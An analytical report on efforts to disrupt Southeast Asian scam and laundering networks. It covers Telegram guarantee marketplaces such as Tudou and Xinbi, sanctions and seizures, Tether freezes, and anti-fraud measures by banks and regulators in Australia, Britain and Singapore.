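In the days after police arrested Chen Zhi in Cambodia in January 2026, Elliptic saw activity in Tudou's main administrative wallets drop suddenly, and Tudou's public groups stopped trading. Robinson attributes the closure to pressure from Chinese law enforcement. Chinese authorities regard Huione, which owns part of Tudou, as a subsidiary of Chen's Prince Group, and in April they had Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, extradited.

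Tudou had handled about $12 billion by then, and it left behind channels with hundreds of thousands of subscribers. Three other markets soon announced that they had bought its assets:

| Buyer | Date of claim (2026) | What it said it had bought | What d'Eon could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyi | 19 February | Usernames, special phone numbers and over 1,800 vendor groups, for $2.5 million in all | Four of Tudou's usernames |
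| Timi | 21 February | Over 2,000 vendor groups, with no price | Nothing |
| Tiancheng | 18 March | Main channels and over 1,800 vendor groups, for 5 million USDT | Main channels, with over 570,000 members |

The three markets can't all have bought the same groups. The groups belonged to independent vendors who had rented Tudou's name and escrow service, so each buyer acquired only a chance to recruit those vendors. Tiancheng offered vendors three months without service fees and a month of help attracting customers. d'Eon found no money moving between the three markets' deposit wallets in a sample of recent transfers, which suggests that they really are competitors.

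Tiancheng published an itemised bill. It said it had paid 1 million USDT for Tudou's main directory channel, 740,000 for the channel where vendors advertised and 1.08 million for a gambling channel. The 1,800 vendor groups cost 360,000 USDT, or about 200 each. In total it paid about 5 million USDT for the core channels of a market that had handled $12 billion:

5 million ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04 percent.

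Tiancheng had a reason to exaggerate the price, since it was advertising its wealth to nervous vendors, so the true cost may have been lower still. But the $12 billion is the money that passed through Tudou, and Tudou's income could have been far smaller. Assuming an invented but plausible fee of half a percent, Tudou earned $60 million over its lifetime, and the channels cost Tiancheng about 8 percent of that.

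The price may also have been low because the channels weren't worth much. According to d'Eon, Xinbi took over much of Tudou's trade without claiming to have bought any of its channels. Tiancheng did take over channels, but apparently didn't win the trust of Tudou's customers. Message traffic in one of those channels was climbing again by early March, yet all the markets other than Xinbi together accounted for less than 10 percent of the deposits in CertiK's data, which run to April.

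### Britain sanctions Xinbi

On 26 March 2026 Britain became the first country to sanction Xinbi. British sanctions had worked against BYEX, a cryptocurrency exchange that shut down in 2025, according to TRM Labs' *UK Becomes First Country to Sanction Xinbi*. Telegram did not answer WIRED's questions about why it still hosted Xinbi after the sanctions.

Xinbi had been preparing to operate without Telegram. In June 2025 it began promoting SafeW, an encrypted messaging app from a Singapore company, and XinbiPay, also called NewPay, a payment app developed by a Cambodian company. The British sanctions covered neither app, but both were still small. In March 2026 Xinbi's escrow service had about 435,690 subscribers on Telegram and 20,909 on SafeW. XinbiPay's main withdrawal wallet had received about $250 million in its first three months, or $2.7 million a day. Robinson put Xinbi's total volume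 around that time at $35 million a day, so the wallet's share would have been about 8 percent.

CertiK estimated that deposits across the surviving markets fell by about 40 percent in April, to $1.22 billion. Its data stopped on 22 April, so it scaled up the figure to a full month. The same analysis gives April's total as $92 million, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since 22 days at the estimated rate would be about $900 million. More seriously, CertiK counts only deposits to addresses it has identified, and markets change addresses often, especially under pressure. Some of the missing money may have gone to new Xinbi addresses that CertiK had not yet found.

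Elliptic's and TRM Labs' running totals for Xinbi differ on whether its business then slowed. Elliptic's total rose from $8.4 billion in May 2025 to $21 billion in April 2026, an average of $1.15 billion a month. By 9 September it had reached at least $24 billion, which implies only about $600 million a month after April. *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that TRM Labs' total rose from $24.2 billion in March to over $36 billion in September. TRM Labs counts money both going in and coming out, so the increase should be halved for comparison. That gives about $1.1 billion a month over five and a half months, which would mean no slowdown.

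Both companies also raise their totals when they discover old wallets. Elliptic's figure for Tudou, for example, rose from about $12 billion when the market closed to $14.6 billion in Robinson's later commentary. The sanctions may have cut Xinbi's volume by nearly half or left it unchanged. Determining which would require a monthly series that tracks the same wallets throughout.

### The United States seizes Xinbi's channels

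The United States went much further in September 2026, when a federal court authorised the seizure of the Telegram channels that hosted Xinbi. On 9 September, the Treasury sanctioned the market and the developers of SafeW and XinbiPay. US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* says that criminals had moved to Xinbi after the action against Huione and that the two markets had overlapping customers.

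*US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that Xinbi's main channel disappeared that day and many associated usernames stopped working. The week before, the security company DarkTower had counted more than 4,600 criminal vendors on Xinbi. With Tether's help, prosecutors also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets, about a day and a half of Xinbi's $35 million daily volume. Xinbi told users it would switch to another stablecoin, USDD.

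According to Muncaster, Elliptic reported that Xinbi appeared to be offline. Robinson expected it to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make that very difficult. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force*, a list of the group's actions last updated on 24 November, includes two announcements newer than the Xinbi seizure, and neither headline mentions another escrow market. As of early December 2026, there is no good public measurement of where Xinbi's vendors went. Telegram's ban in May 2025 also seemed successful for the first few days, so the lack of an immediate relaunch would be more encouraging if it had lasted for months and rival markets had not grown.

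### Did the whole market shrink?

The main markets' combined volume helps show whether customers left or switched to a rival, but nobody has published a complete series. The table uses figures from Elliptic and Robinson, which are at least related sources. *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier, 2026) gives the late-2025 figure.

| Period | Markets counted | Approximate monthly volume |
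|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | Huione | Over $1.3 billion |
| Late 2025 | Tudou and Xinbi | Nearly $2 billion |
| About April 2026 | Xinbi | $1.05 billion |
| April to September 2026 | Xinbi | $0.6 billion |

The 2024 row leaves out Xinbi, which handled $8.4 billion between 2022 and May 2025. That averages a little over $200 million a month, and its volume in late 2024 was probably well above average. Together, the two markets handled at least $1.5 billion a month before the bans, and possibly close to $2 billion. By late 2025 the total was at least as high. Elliptic found that volume dipped briefly after the bans and then reached a record. Flare's *The Prehistory of Chinese-Language Guarantee Marketplaces* also concludes that the action displaced Huione without reducing the total, and counts more than 30 successors within months.

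The scam industry was expanding, so the total might have grown faster without the bans. But that would be a smaller success than Robinson predicted in May 2025, when he told WIRED that the takedown would put "a real dent" in scammers' abilities.

Tudou's closure seems to have had a larger effect. If Xinbi handled $1.05 billion in April 2026 and had 90 percent of the market, all the markets together handled about $1.2 billion, which matches CertiK's estimate for that month. This is roughly 40 percent below the late-2025 figure for Tudou and Xinbi. CertiK's data also show a decline before the British sanctions, with monthly deposits at the surviving markets falling from $2.4 billion to $2.5 billion in December and January to between $1.6 billion and $2.1 billion in February and March. Deposits should have risen if Tudou's customers had simply moved to those markets.

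Other events could explain much of that fall. Thousands of people were leaving Cambodia's compounds in the same weeks, so the markets would have had fewer active customers even if Tudou had stayed open. The Chinese New Year holiday also fell in February. Some vendors may have moved to private groups whose wallets nobody has identified. The closure probably helped shrink the market, but these figures can't separate its effect from the crackdown's.

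### Why the billions are not stolen money

All of these volumes are gross flows, which include every payment that reaches a market's wallets and can count the same money several times. In a hypothetical case, a crew puts $100,000 from one victim into escrow, and the market passes it to a launderer. A count of both incoming and outgoing payments records $200,000. If the launderer then spends $50,000 on other vendors through the same market, the count reaches $300,000, although the victim lost $100,000.

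Adding a market's volume to that of its payment company can count the same money twice. Elliptic's announcement about an FBI action against Huione in June 2026 calls Huione a $134 billion operation, the sum of $31 billion through the marketplace and $103 billion through Huione Pay, the group's payment business. But the marketplace's vendors used Huione Pay wallets, so both figures presumably include some of the same dollars. Gambling, capital flight and ordinary transfers between a market's own wallets can also add to the totals.

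Gross flows can still show whether people are using a market more or less if the amount of double counting stays roughly constant. That amount may have changed at Xinbi, which began moving some customers into its own wallets in December 2025. Transfers between customers inside that system are harder for outsiders to see, so a fall in visible volume might partly reflect the move to those wallets rather than less use of the market.

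### Why Telegram mattered more than sanctions

Sanctions threaten people and companies that need banks, exchanges or Western customers. BYEX, for example, needed other exchanges to accept its transfers. Xinbi's vendors use aliases, take payment in USDT and have no obvious reason to care that Britain has sanctioned the market. The British sanctions could damage Xinbi mainly by persuading companies that served it to stop, but Telegram continued to serve it for more than five months.

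Telegram had more direct power over the markets because users changed markets quickly but were much less willing to change apps. When Huione lost its channels, its customers mostly refused to follow it to ChatMe but readily moved to Tudou, another market on Telegram. Xinbi promoted SafeW for nine months and still had over 20 times as many subscribers on Telegram as on SafeW.

FinCEN's action probably still mattered, because it gave Telegram a reason to act. The American action of September 2026 combined sanctions, a court order against the channels and a seizure of funds, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Tudou closed without a Telegram ban, after China and Cambodia acted against the people around it. Arresting a market's protectors can evidently be as effective as removing its channels, but it requires a government that is able and willing to arrest them.

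The bans failed mainly because Telegram did not repeat them. Removing a channel destroys its subscriber list and old messages, but the vendors keep their customers' details, their stock and their skills. Xinbi only had to reopen and tell people where to find it. Dabai offers its vendors a service to restore groups that Telegram has deleted. PayPal had more success against booters because it kept closing their replacement accounts.

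Telegram could probably keep finding guarantee marketplaces without much difficulty. They attract customers through public channels that list their names and vendors, so a market can't hide from Telegram's moderators without losing new customers. Regular removals would push the trade into private groups and apps like SafeW, where police would see less of it but strangers would have more trouble finding a launderer they trusted. In July 2026 Telegram was still hosting Tiancheng, which had inherited more than 570,000 members from Tudou.

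## Freezing stablecoins and tracing laundered money

Guarantee marketplaces depend on Tether as well as Telegram. Tether can freeze USDT without knowing who holds it or where that person lives, so a freeze can reach money that raids and website seizures miss, provided Tether learns the right address before the holder moves the money.

### Following one man's savings

An American of about 60, who had taken his pension early as a lump sum, met someone online who coached him through an investment. He sent about $370,000 in USDC, $70,000 in bitcoin and $25,000 in ether from his Coinbase account to a fake trading platform, and lost his life savings. USDC is a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a blockchain (a public record of transactions) that carries stablecoins.

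Griffin and Mei's *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* traces money from many other customers of Coinbase and its competitor Crypto.com to the same collecting address, often within twelve hours. The scammers swapped much of it for USDT, passed it through more addresses, and sent most of it to accounts at Binance, with some large transfers going to OKX and Huobi. All three exchanges were founded in Asia and can turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

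Several companies could have intervened. Coinbase could have refused to send the money if it had known the address belonged to criminals. Circle could have frozen the USDC, which made up four-fifths of the total, before the scammers swapped it. Nobody could freeze the bitcoin or ether in the scammers' own wallets, because no company issues those currencies. Tether could have frozen any money the scammers swapped for USDT. Binance could have blocked the account where the money arrived, and it should have had the account holder's name.

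Exchanges also had a chance to notice the fraud before victims sent their largest deposits, because scammers often let a victim withdraw a small "profit" to build trust. Griffin and Mei found 98,682 payments a year that fit this pattern between 2021 and 2023, including 16,852 to Coinbase accounts and 14,183 to Crypto.com accounts. They identified the payments by size and source, so some were probably something else. But 78 percent of all the payments came from addresses with more than ten transactions, so an exchange that monitored incoming payments could have recognised many of the senders and warned its customers.

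### How a freeze works

The software that runs USDT on each blockchain includes a list of blocked addresses. Once Tether adds an address, its owner can still receive USDT but can't send any. Tether can also delete the blocked balance and issue the same amount to someone else, such as the police. BlockSec (2026), a blockchain security company, explains that no court or exchange can block an address directly, so a judge has to order Tether to do it.

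USDT is a more promising chokepoint because criminals use it heavily. It accounted for 78 percent of the $1.7 trillion that moved through the addresses in the networks Griffin and Mei studied. Stablecoins made up over 84 percent of verified cryptocurrency fraud in 2025, according to TRM Labs figures cited in *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026).

American authorities also have leverage over Tether, which is based in El Salvador but registered with the US Treasury as a money services business. *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery, reports that Tether had blocked all 180 Ethereum and Tron addresses on the US sanctions list. More than four in five freezes now take place on the Tron blockchain.

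Those 180 are less than 2 percent of the addresses Tether has blocked, and somebody had to identify the rest. Fanusie and Terry (2025), in *Stablecoin Markets and Mitigating Illicit Finance*, explain that issuers check the identity of their direct clients, who are mostly large organisations. The coins then pass between people the issuer has never checked. Tether can see every address but usually can't tell which ones belong to scammers.

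### What a cost of 0.33 percent implies

Griffin and Mei started with 9,899 addresses that victims and investigators had linked to romance-baiting. The Ethereum addresses had received $8.3 billion, about 70 percent of the total, so the researchers focused on those. Their software followed each payment through up to five transfers and stopped when it reached an exchange or an address too busy to attribute to one owner. If an exchange account had received more than $100,000, they assumed it probably belonged to the scammers, because scammers rarely send victims that much. They then added other accounts that had received large sums from the same senders.

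These accounts took in an average of $27.8 billion a year between 2021 and 2023. Stricter tracing rules reduced the estimate to $16.9 billion, and looser ones raised it to $33.8 billion. These figures don't measure victims' losses, because the same accounts may have received the gangs' other income, and the researchers could not follow addresses that nobody had reported. About $5.6 billion a year came from five exchanges popular with Western customers. Griffin owns the company whose tracing tools the researchers used. The company also does recovery work, so he has an interest in showing that tracing works.

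The scammers paid about 0.33 percent in transaction fees, or roughly $1,500 on the American's $465,000 in savings. Griffin and Mei compare this with earlier estimates of 7 to 16 percent for carrying euro notes from Europe to Colombia and 4 to 20 percent for launderers' commissions. At those commissions, laundering the savings would have cost between $18,600 and $93,000.

This comparison exaggerates the saving because the 0.33 percent covers only blockchain fees. It leaves out the cost of getting money into and out of exchanges, including whatever a launderer charges for the risk of arrest. Low fees also don't prove that launderers were under little pressure, since they could have paid almost nothing in fees and still lost large sums to freezes.

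The scammers' behaviour is better evidence. The median address stayed in use for 79 days, and most had more than twenty transactions, so operators evidently felt little need to replace them. They had good reason, since Bitquery's yearly counts add up to only 1,616 freezes for all kinds of crime from 2021 to 2023, compared with 4,166 by Tether in 2025 alone.

Freezes probably now cost criminals more than transaction fees do. BlockSec found that Tether froze $1.26 billion in 2025. Criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency that year, according to Chainalysis estimates in Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The freezes equaled about 1.5 percent of that amount, nearly five times the old transaction fees. This comparison is rough, because Tether also freezes money for reasons unrelated to laundering, and launderers use other currencies too.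 But a 1.5 percent loss would be small compared with the commissions that launderers used to charge for handling cash.

### Frozen totals and annual losses

Officials and companies publish several totals, which cover different periods and kinds of crime:

| What the figure counts | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| USDT at addresses when Tether froze them, for any reason (Bitquery) | $5.85 billion | November 2017 to 12 August 2026 |
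| USDT frozen in one year, for any reason (BlockSec) | $1.26 billion | 2025 |
| Cryptocurrency restrained by the Scam Center Strike Force and its partners | $1.08 billion | Cumulative to 24 November 2026 |
| Americans' reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud (FBI) | $7.2 billion | 2025 |

In April 2026, the Strike Force and its partners announced that they had restrained more than $700 million, meaning the holders could no longer move it. By 24 November, the total on the US Department of Justice page had reached about $1.08 billion. That is 15 percent of the losses reported in 2025, but the percentage is misleading because the restraints built up over several years. The team already had about $402 million when the force launched in November 2025, according to the Justice Department's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud*.

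The total therefore grew by about $681 million in a year, equal to 9 percent of the losses reported in 2025. The true share is probably lower, because many victims never report their losses and some of the restrained money may have come from people outside the United States. The increase is far larger than the $3.8 million that companies froze during the Disruption Week of May 2026.

The Justice Department (2026) gave a much larger figure on 24 November 2026, quoting the FBI director as saying that the bureau had seized nearly $17 billion in its campaign against scam centres. The announcement doesn't break down the total, but the Prince Group bitcoin, worth about $15 billion when prosecutors filed their case, could account for most of it.

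Tether's total is also a poor guide to how much scam money it has stopped. In January 2026 it blocked $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze to that point, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). BlockSec (2026) reports that Tether froze $344 million linked to Iran in April and another $131 million in July. Tether doesn't publish its reasons for blocking each address, so outsiders can't calculate the share of the total that came from fraud.

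### Many blocked addresses were nearly empty

Bitquery reconstructed the balance that each of the 11,045 blocked addresses held when it was frozen. About 2,170 held nothing and another 1,477 held less than $1,000, so a third of the freezes caught little or no money. The richest tenth of the addresses with any balance held over 80 percent of the value, which makes the number of blocked addresses a very poor measure of how much money Tether froze.

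Blocking an empty address can still be useful if people keep paying into it. Bitquery found that $918 million had arrived at addresses after they were blocked. The owners can't spend that money, but the senders can't get it back either unless Tether intervenes.

The analysis also compares how much money had left each group of addresses with how long they had been in use:

| Time from first payment received to freeze | Share already gone, Ethereum | Share already gone, Tron |
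|---|---|---|
| 7 days or less | 41% | 72% |
| 8 to 30 days | 72% | 82% |
| 31 to 180 days | 72% | 95% |
| More than 180 days | 88% | 99% |

Bitquery concludes that Tether's success depends almost entirely on its speed. But some of this pattern arises because the total an address has received grows over time, even if the balance Tether can freeze does not. Suppose an address receives $10,000 every day and sends it on the next day. If Tether blocks it on day 7, the address has received $70,000 and sent on $60,000, or 86 percent. By day 180, it has received $1.8 million and sent on all but $10,000, or more than 99 percent. Tether freezes $10,000 either way, although the earlier freeze forces the owner to find a new address sooner.

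This analysis measures the delay from when the address first receives money, which may be long before anyone tells Tether about a crime. Measuring from when police or an exchange reported the address would be a better test of Tether's speed. Some of the delay certainly arises outside Tether. *Structural Limits of Financial Controls in Scam-Compound Economies*, a paper from a victims' group called the Global Anti-Scam Organization, reports that victims usually go to general police desks or online portals. Officers often tell them that the money is unrecoverable, and by the time a case reaches someone who can trace cryptocurrency, launderers have mixed and converted it.

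A later freeze may catch money that escapes an earlier one. Addresses that Tether blocked within a week sent $629 million to other addresses that it later blocked. That was 2.4 times as much as Bitquery could trace to all identified exchanges, though Bitquery could not identify where most of the escaping money went.

### The launderers behind the wallets

Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of all the illicit cryptocurrency laundering that Chainalysis identified. The company counted nearly 1,800 active wallets in these networks that year, up from a handful a few years earlier, and each handled about $9 million on average. Some of the increase in wallets may reflect better detection, and the networks also serve criminals other than scammers. But with so many wallets, a network could lose several and keep operating.

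The Global Anti-Scam Organization argues that the trusted traders who turn cryptocurrency into cash are much harder to replace than wallets, which change quickly. These traders deal with customers outside the exchanges, and some work for several syndicates. The group says that traders quit when countries require licences and make repeated dealing with criminals a serious offence. The claim is plausible but untested, since the group offers no figures and names no country where this happened. Fanusie and Terry also recommend a crackdown on this kind of trading abroad.

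Traders' commissions would be a good measure of whether enforcement is working, and a more informative one than the number of blocked wallets. If freezes and arrests are making the work riskier, traders should demand a larger cut, leaving scam crews with less of each victim's money.

### Could scammers abandon USDT?

Some cryptocurrencies have no issuer that can freeze them. Griffin and Mei found scammers swapping some of their money into DAI, a software-managed stablecoin that users believe the police cannot reach. Xinbi also announced a switch from USDT to USDD.

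Juvinski and colleagues cite research showing that enforcement reduced illicit use of mixers, which blend many people's funds to hide where they came from, but that criminals moved to other services. Criminals could similarly move away from USDT. Stablecoins' large share of fraud in 2025 suggests that most hadn't yet left for currencies like bitcoin, but it doesn't show whether they had switched from USDT to another stablecoin.

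Launderers most likely stay with USDT because brokers and suppliers want it. If freezes cost a launderer about 1.5 percent, switching makes sense only if the alternative adds less than 1.5 percent to the cost of cashing out. More freezes would strengthen the case for switching, so Tether's power over launderers is limited by how easily they can sell something else.

Regulators may be able to make the alternatives less attractive. According to BlockSec, new laws in the United States and Hong Kong are making the ability to freeze coins a condition of an issuer's licence. Akin's *Cryptolink Newsletter April 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that the US Treasury has proposed detailed rules on issuers' duties to prevent laundering and comply with sanctions. These rules work only where there is a company to regulate. Jiang (2026), in *Crypto Money Laundering*, considers reliance on trusted intermediaries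 the main weakness of the current legal framework. But she argues that decentralisation is a matter of degree, so a nominally decentralised service may still be run by people a regulator could reach.

Restrictions on payments can also shift fraud toward victims in other countries. Griffin and Mei found large flows into the scam networks in 2020 from exchanges popular in Asia, which they attribute to Chinese victims. After China banned cryptocurrency trading in late 2021, the money appeared to come increasingly from Americans and Europeans. An exchange is only a rough guide to its customers' nationality, but the timing suggests that scammers were turning away from Chinese victims two years before the offensive in Kokang.

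### Returning the money

American prosecutors usually have to win a civil forfeiture case before victims can get frozen money back, and victims then have to show that some of the money is theirs. Foley & Lardner's *D.C. U.S. Attorney’s Office Seizes on Crypto Crime Enforcement Opportunity* argues that these cases can also reach accounts at foreign exchanges.

Tracing alone sometimes can't settle who owns frozen money, even though the blockchain records every transfer correctly. Suppose a wallet receives $100,000 from Anna on Monday and $100,000 from Ben on Tuesday. On Wednesday the launderer sends $100,000 away, and on Thursday Tether freezes the rest. Griffin and Mei's software treats the first money in as the first to leave, which would make the frozen $100,000 Ben's. The Global Anti-Scam Organization says that syndicates often spend the newest money first, which would make it Anna's. A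 court could also split it equally between them.

The Strike Force says it wants to return money to victims whenever possible. The Justice Department's April announcement and the force's own page both give a total for cryptocurrency restrained, but neither gives a total for money repaid. If people are warned early enough, the money stays in their accounts and nobody has to decide later who owns it. The FBI estimates that its agents have prevented more than $690 million in losses by contacting over 11,000 Americans.

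### Freezing without a judge

Tether can block an address without a court order and without warning the owner. The Strike Force has also relied partly on cryptocurrency companies to restrain funds voluntarily. The argument for acting without a court order is that an order can take days, while a transfer takes seconds. The objection is that a private company can take away someone's money before anyone has tested the evidence, and can then delete the tokens.

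By August 2026 Tether had unfrozen 1,303 addresses, which had held about $750 million when it froze them. The median freeze lasted 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron, where most of the releases happened. These medians exclude addresses that are still frozen. Tether publishes no appeals process, according to Bitquery, and someone with $600 in a frozen wallet is unlikely to hire a lawyer to recover it.

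Bitquery treats the blocks on the 1,303 released addresses as mistakes, mainly because companies that label suspicious addresses had flagged only four of them. But the same companies had flagged only about 5 percent of the addresses that remain blocked, so the absence of a flag doesn't prove innocence. Some owners may have won release by settling a case or handing over part of the money. Even so, at least some of the blocks were very likely mistakes.

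The chance of release is also higher than people often say. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026), a law firm's guide, states that Tether has unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses it has ever blocked, but BlockSec's 3.6 percent figure covers only addresses that Tether both blocked and released in 2025. In Bitquery's longer record, Tether has released 12 percent. Circle has reversed 28 percent of its freezes on Ethereum, compared with 11 percent for Tether, which could mean either that Circle makes more mistakes or that it corrects more of them.

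Faster freezes could produce more mistakes, especially if software chose the targets. Juvinski and colleagues count about 55 million addresses that have used USDT or USDC on Ethereum, of which roughly 364,000 are malicious or suspicious. Suppose a detection program caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the others:

| Invented example | Addresses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
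| Malicious or suspicious | 364,000 | 328,000 |
| All others | 54.6 million | 546,000 |

More than 60 percent of the flagged addresses would belong to people with no known connection to crime. Such a program could still help investigators choose which addresses to examine, but Tether could not fairly freeze every address the program flagged.

One compromise would be to let Tether freeze money immediately but require it to lift the freeze after a few weeks unless the police obtained a court order. Tether would also have to tell the owner how to object, and wait for a ruling before deleting the balance. A launderer would lose access as quickly as before, while an innocent owner would wait weeks instead of a year. Without enough investigators and judges to meet the deadline, however, Tether would have to release stolen money to launderers.

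## Stopping payments at victims' banks and phone networks

A stablecoin freeze can stop money only after it has left the victim. Banks and phone companies in the victim's country can act earlier, by blocking a scammer's first text or holding a payment, and these controls work wherever the scammer is. Australia, Britain and Singapore have each tried a different mix of them.

The table combines figures from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The figures from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, cover authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which scammers trick customers into transferring money themselves.

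| Year | Australia, all reported scams | UK, APP fraud | Singapore, January to June only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8 billion | £583 million | – |
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion | £485 million | S$342 million |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion | £460 million | S$309 million |
| 2024 | A$2.0 billion | £484 million | S$522 million |
| 2025 | A$2.2 billion | £576 million | S$500 million |
| 2026 | – | – | S$411 million |

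### Australia's fall came before most of its measures

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 to share data among banks, phone companies, online platforms and police. Reported losses peaked in 2022, fell by about a third over the next two years, then rose 7.8 percent in 2025, which left them 29.7 percent below the peak, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, a statement from the ACCC, the consumer regulator that runs the centre.

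Several of Australia's best-known measures came too late to explain the fall. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. The Act sets anti-scam principles for whole industries, to be backed by mandatory codes, but it binds an industry only after the government designates it. By March 2026 the government had yet to designate banks, phone companies or digital platforms. *Wrong direction*, a statement by the Australian consumer group Consumer Action, criticised the law for "gathering dust". In 2025 banks were still introducing name checks, which warn customers if the name they type differs from the name on the receiving account. A compulsory register of the brand names that can appear as the sender of a text was not due to start until July 2026.

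Text blocking fits the timing better, since 2023 was the first full year of the rules that require it. Phone companies blocked 153.5 million scam texts in 2025, and reports of scam texts to Scamwatch, the centre's reporting site, fell from 77,365 to 29,058 in a year. But losses from scams that began with a text rose from A$14.0 million to A$17.9 million. The filters probably stopped many mass messages that rarely fooled anyone. Texts accounted for only about 4 percent of Scamwatch losses in 2024, so even blocking every scam text could hardly have cut national losses by a third.

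Losses from scams that began with a phone call fell much more in 2025, by A$35 million. But losses from scams that began online rose by A$28 million, so scammers may have switched from phone calls to social media and websites.

Better monitoring by banks is a plausible cause of the earlier fall, but the centre gives no figures that separate the effect of monitoring from that of other causes. Some of the banks' newer tools rely on the victim to act. Westpac and ANZ, for example, now let customers lock their own accounts instantly, which helps people who suspect a scam but not those who believe they are making a real investment.

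A rough comparison with the United States is more encouraging. Australians' reported losses to investment scams fell 11.4 percent in 2025, to A$838 million, while Americans' reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud rose 24 percent. If Australian losses had grown at the American rate, they would have been about A$335 million higher. But Australian losses in the "other" category rose by A$290 million that year, so much of the gap could come from how organisations classified the reports.

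Changes in reporting make the trend in losses harder to interpret. Between 2023 and 2024, reports fell 17.8 percent and losses fell 25.9 percent, according to AFIA's *NASC*, a summary from a finance industry association. If people had grown tired of reporting scams, that could explain much of the fall in losses. The National Anti-Scam Centre lists fatigue, better blocking and AI-made scams that victims don't recognise as possible reasons why reports continued to decline in 2025. However, reports that involved a loss rose 11.2 percent in 2025, so the rebound in losses that year was probably real.

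### Cash machines for cryptocurrency

In 2025 cryptocurrency overtook bank transfers as the payment method with the largest losses reported to Scamwatch. Reported losses were A$121 million through cryptocurrency and A$118 million through bank transfers, although there were fewer than half as many cryptocurrency payments. Scammers may have moved to cryptocurrency because banks were watching ordinary transfers more closely, although its wider popularity would have had a similar effect. Name checks do little to stop these losses, because a victim who sends money to her own account at an exchange will see a match.

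Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, targeted crypto ATMs, which convert cash into cryptocurrency. Their number had grown from about 20 in 2019 to more than 2,000 in 2026. AUSTRAC estimates that 85 percent of the heaviest users were moving money under pressure from scammers or as money mules. Police in Tasmania found that the top 15 users there were all victims and had put about A$900,000 into the machines.

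AUSTRAC limited cash deposits to A$5,000 and required scam warnings. The Tasmanian victims had deposited an average of A$60,000 each, which would now take at least 12 deposits, each giving the operator a chance to intervene. AUSTRAC says operators now identify some victims earlier, but it gives no figures for losses before and after the limit. Victims can also still buy cryptocurrency online by bank transfer, a larger route that the limit doesn't cover. Banks can hold or cap those transfers, but the National Anti-Scam Centre reports no results from doing so.

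### Britain makes banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Before this, receiving firms paid little when criminals used their accounts to collect stolen money. The rule excludes payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and firms can refuse claims from customers who took too little care. By the end of March 2026, firms had reimbursed £316 million, or 88 percent of the losses the rule covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

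The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to assess whether the rule also reduced fraud. *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that losses over Faster Payments, Britain's main instant-transfer network, were about 21 percent (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. However, UK Finance reported that APP losses rose 19 percent in 2025.

UK Finance and Frontier can both be right, because they date fraud differently. Suppose a man pays a fake trading platform in March 2024, realises in the summer of 2025 that it was a scam, and has his claim settled that November. UK Finance counts the loss in 2025. Frontier dates losses by when the payment happened, but it would leave this one out because it counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that it could compare recent months fairly with earlier ones.

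That method excludes many of the cases that matter most for romance-baiting. Victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams, according to data that Refundee, a firm that represents victims, gave to Frontier. Frontier accepts that it can't yet judge the rule's effect on long-running scams. Many victims of those scams may also not get their money back, since they must claim within 13 months of the payment under the rule.

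For faster scams, the evidence that the rule worked is fairly good. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, but some firms had much more to lose than others. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent, and some not at all. Part of this pattern could be because firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. But the worst firms' rates had been 25 to 40 times those of the best, which is too wide a gap for one bad year to explain. Firms also told Frontier that the rule had prompted or sped up many of their new controls.

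Some of the fraud may have moved abroad. Personal customers' losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 after several stable years. If the rule pushed all of that extra £39 million abroad, the net fall in fraud was £34 million, less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration. Frontier's estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million would then become a net cost of £10 million to £22 million. This is close to a worst case, since fraud might have grown without the rule.

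Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million. That increase began in spring 2023, months before the regulator finalised the rule, and Frontier's total already includes many of these payments.

Another worry was that customers would become careless if they expected a refund. Frontier found no evidence of this. Only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025, so most could not have become careless because of it. Firms rejected about 3 percent of claims by value for lack of caution, although some complained that carelessness was hard to prove.

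### Singapore rarely uses its strongest power

Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of a victim who refuses to believe they are being scammed. Few other measures override the victim so directly. The police issued 18 orders in the first year.

Losses still fell 17.9 percent in 2025, to S$913 million across 37,308 cases, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). They fell another 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026. Eighteen orders can't have directly caused much of that decline, though the threat of one may have persuaded other victims to listen.

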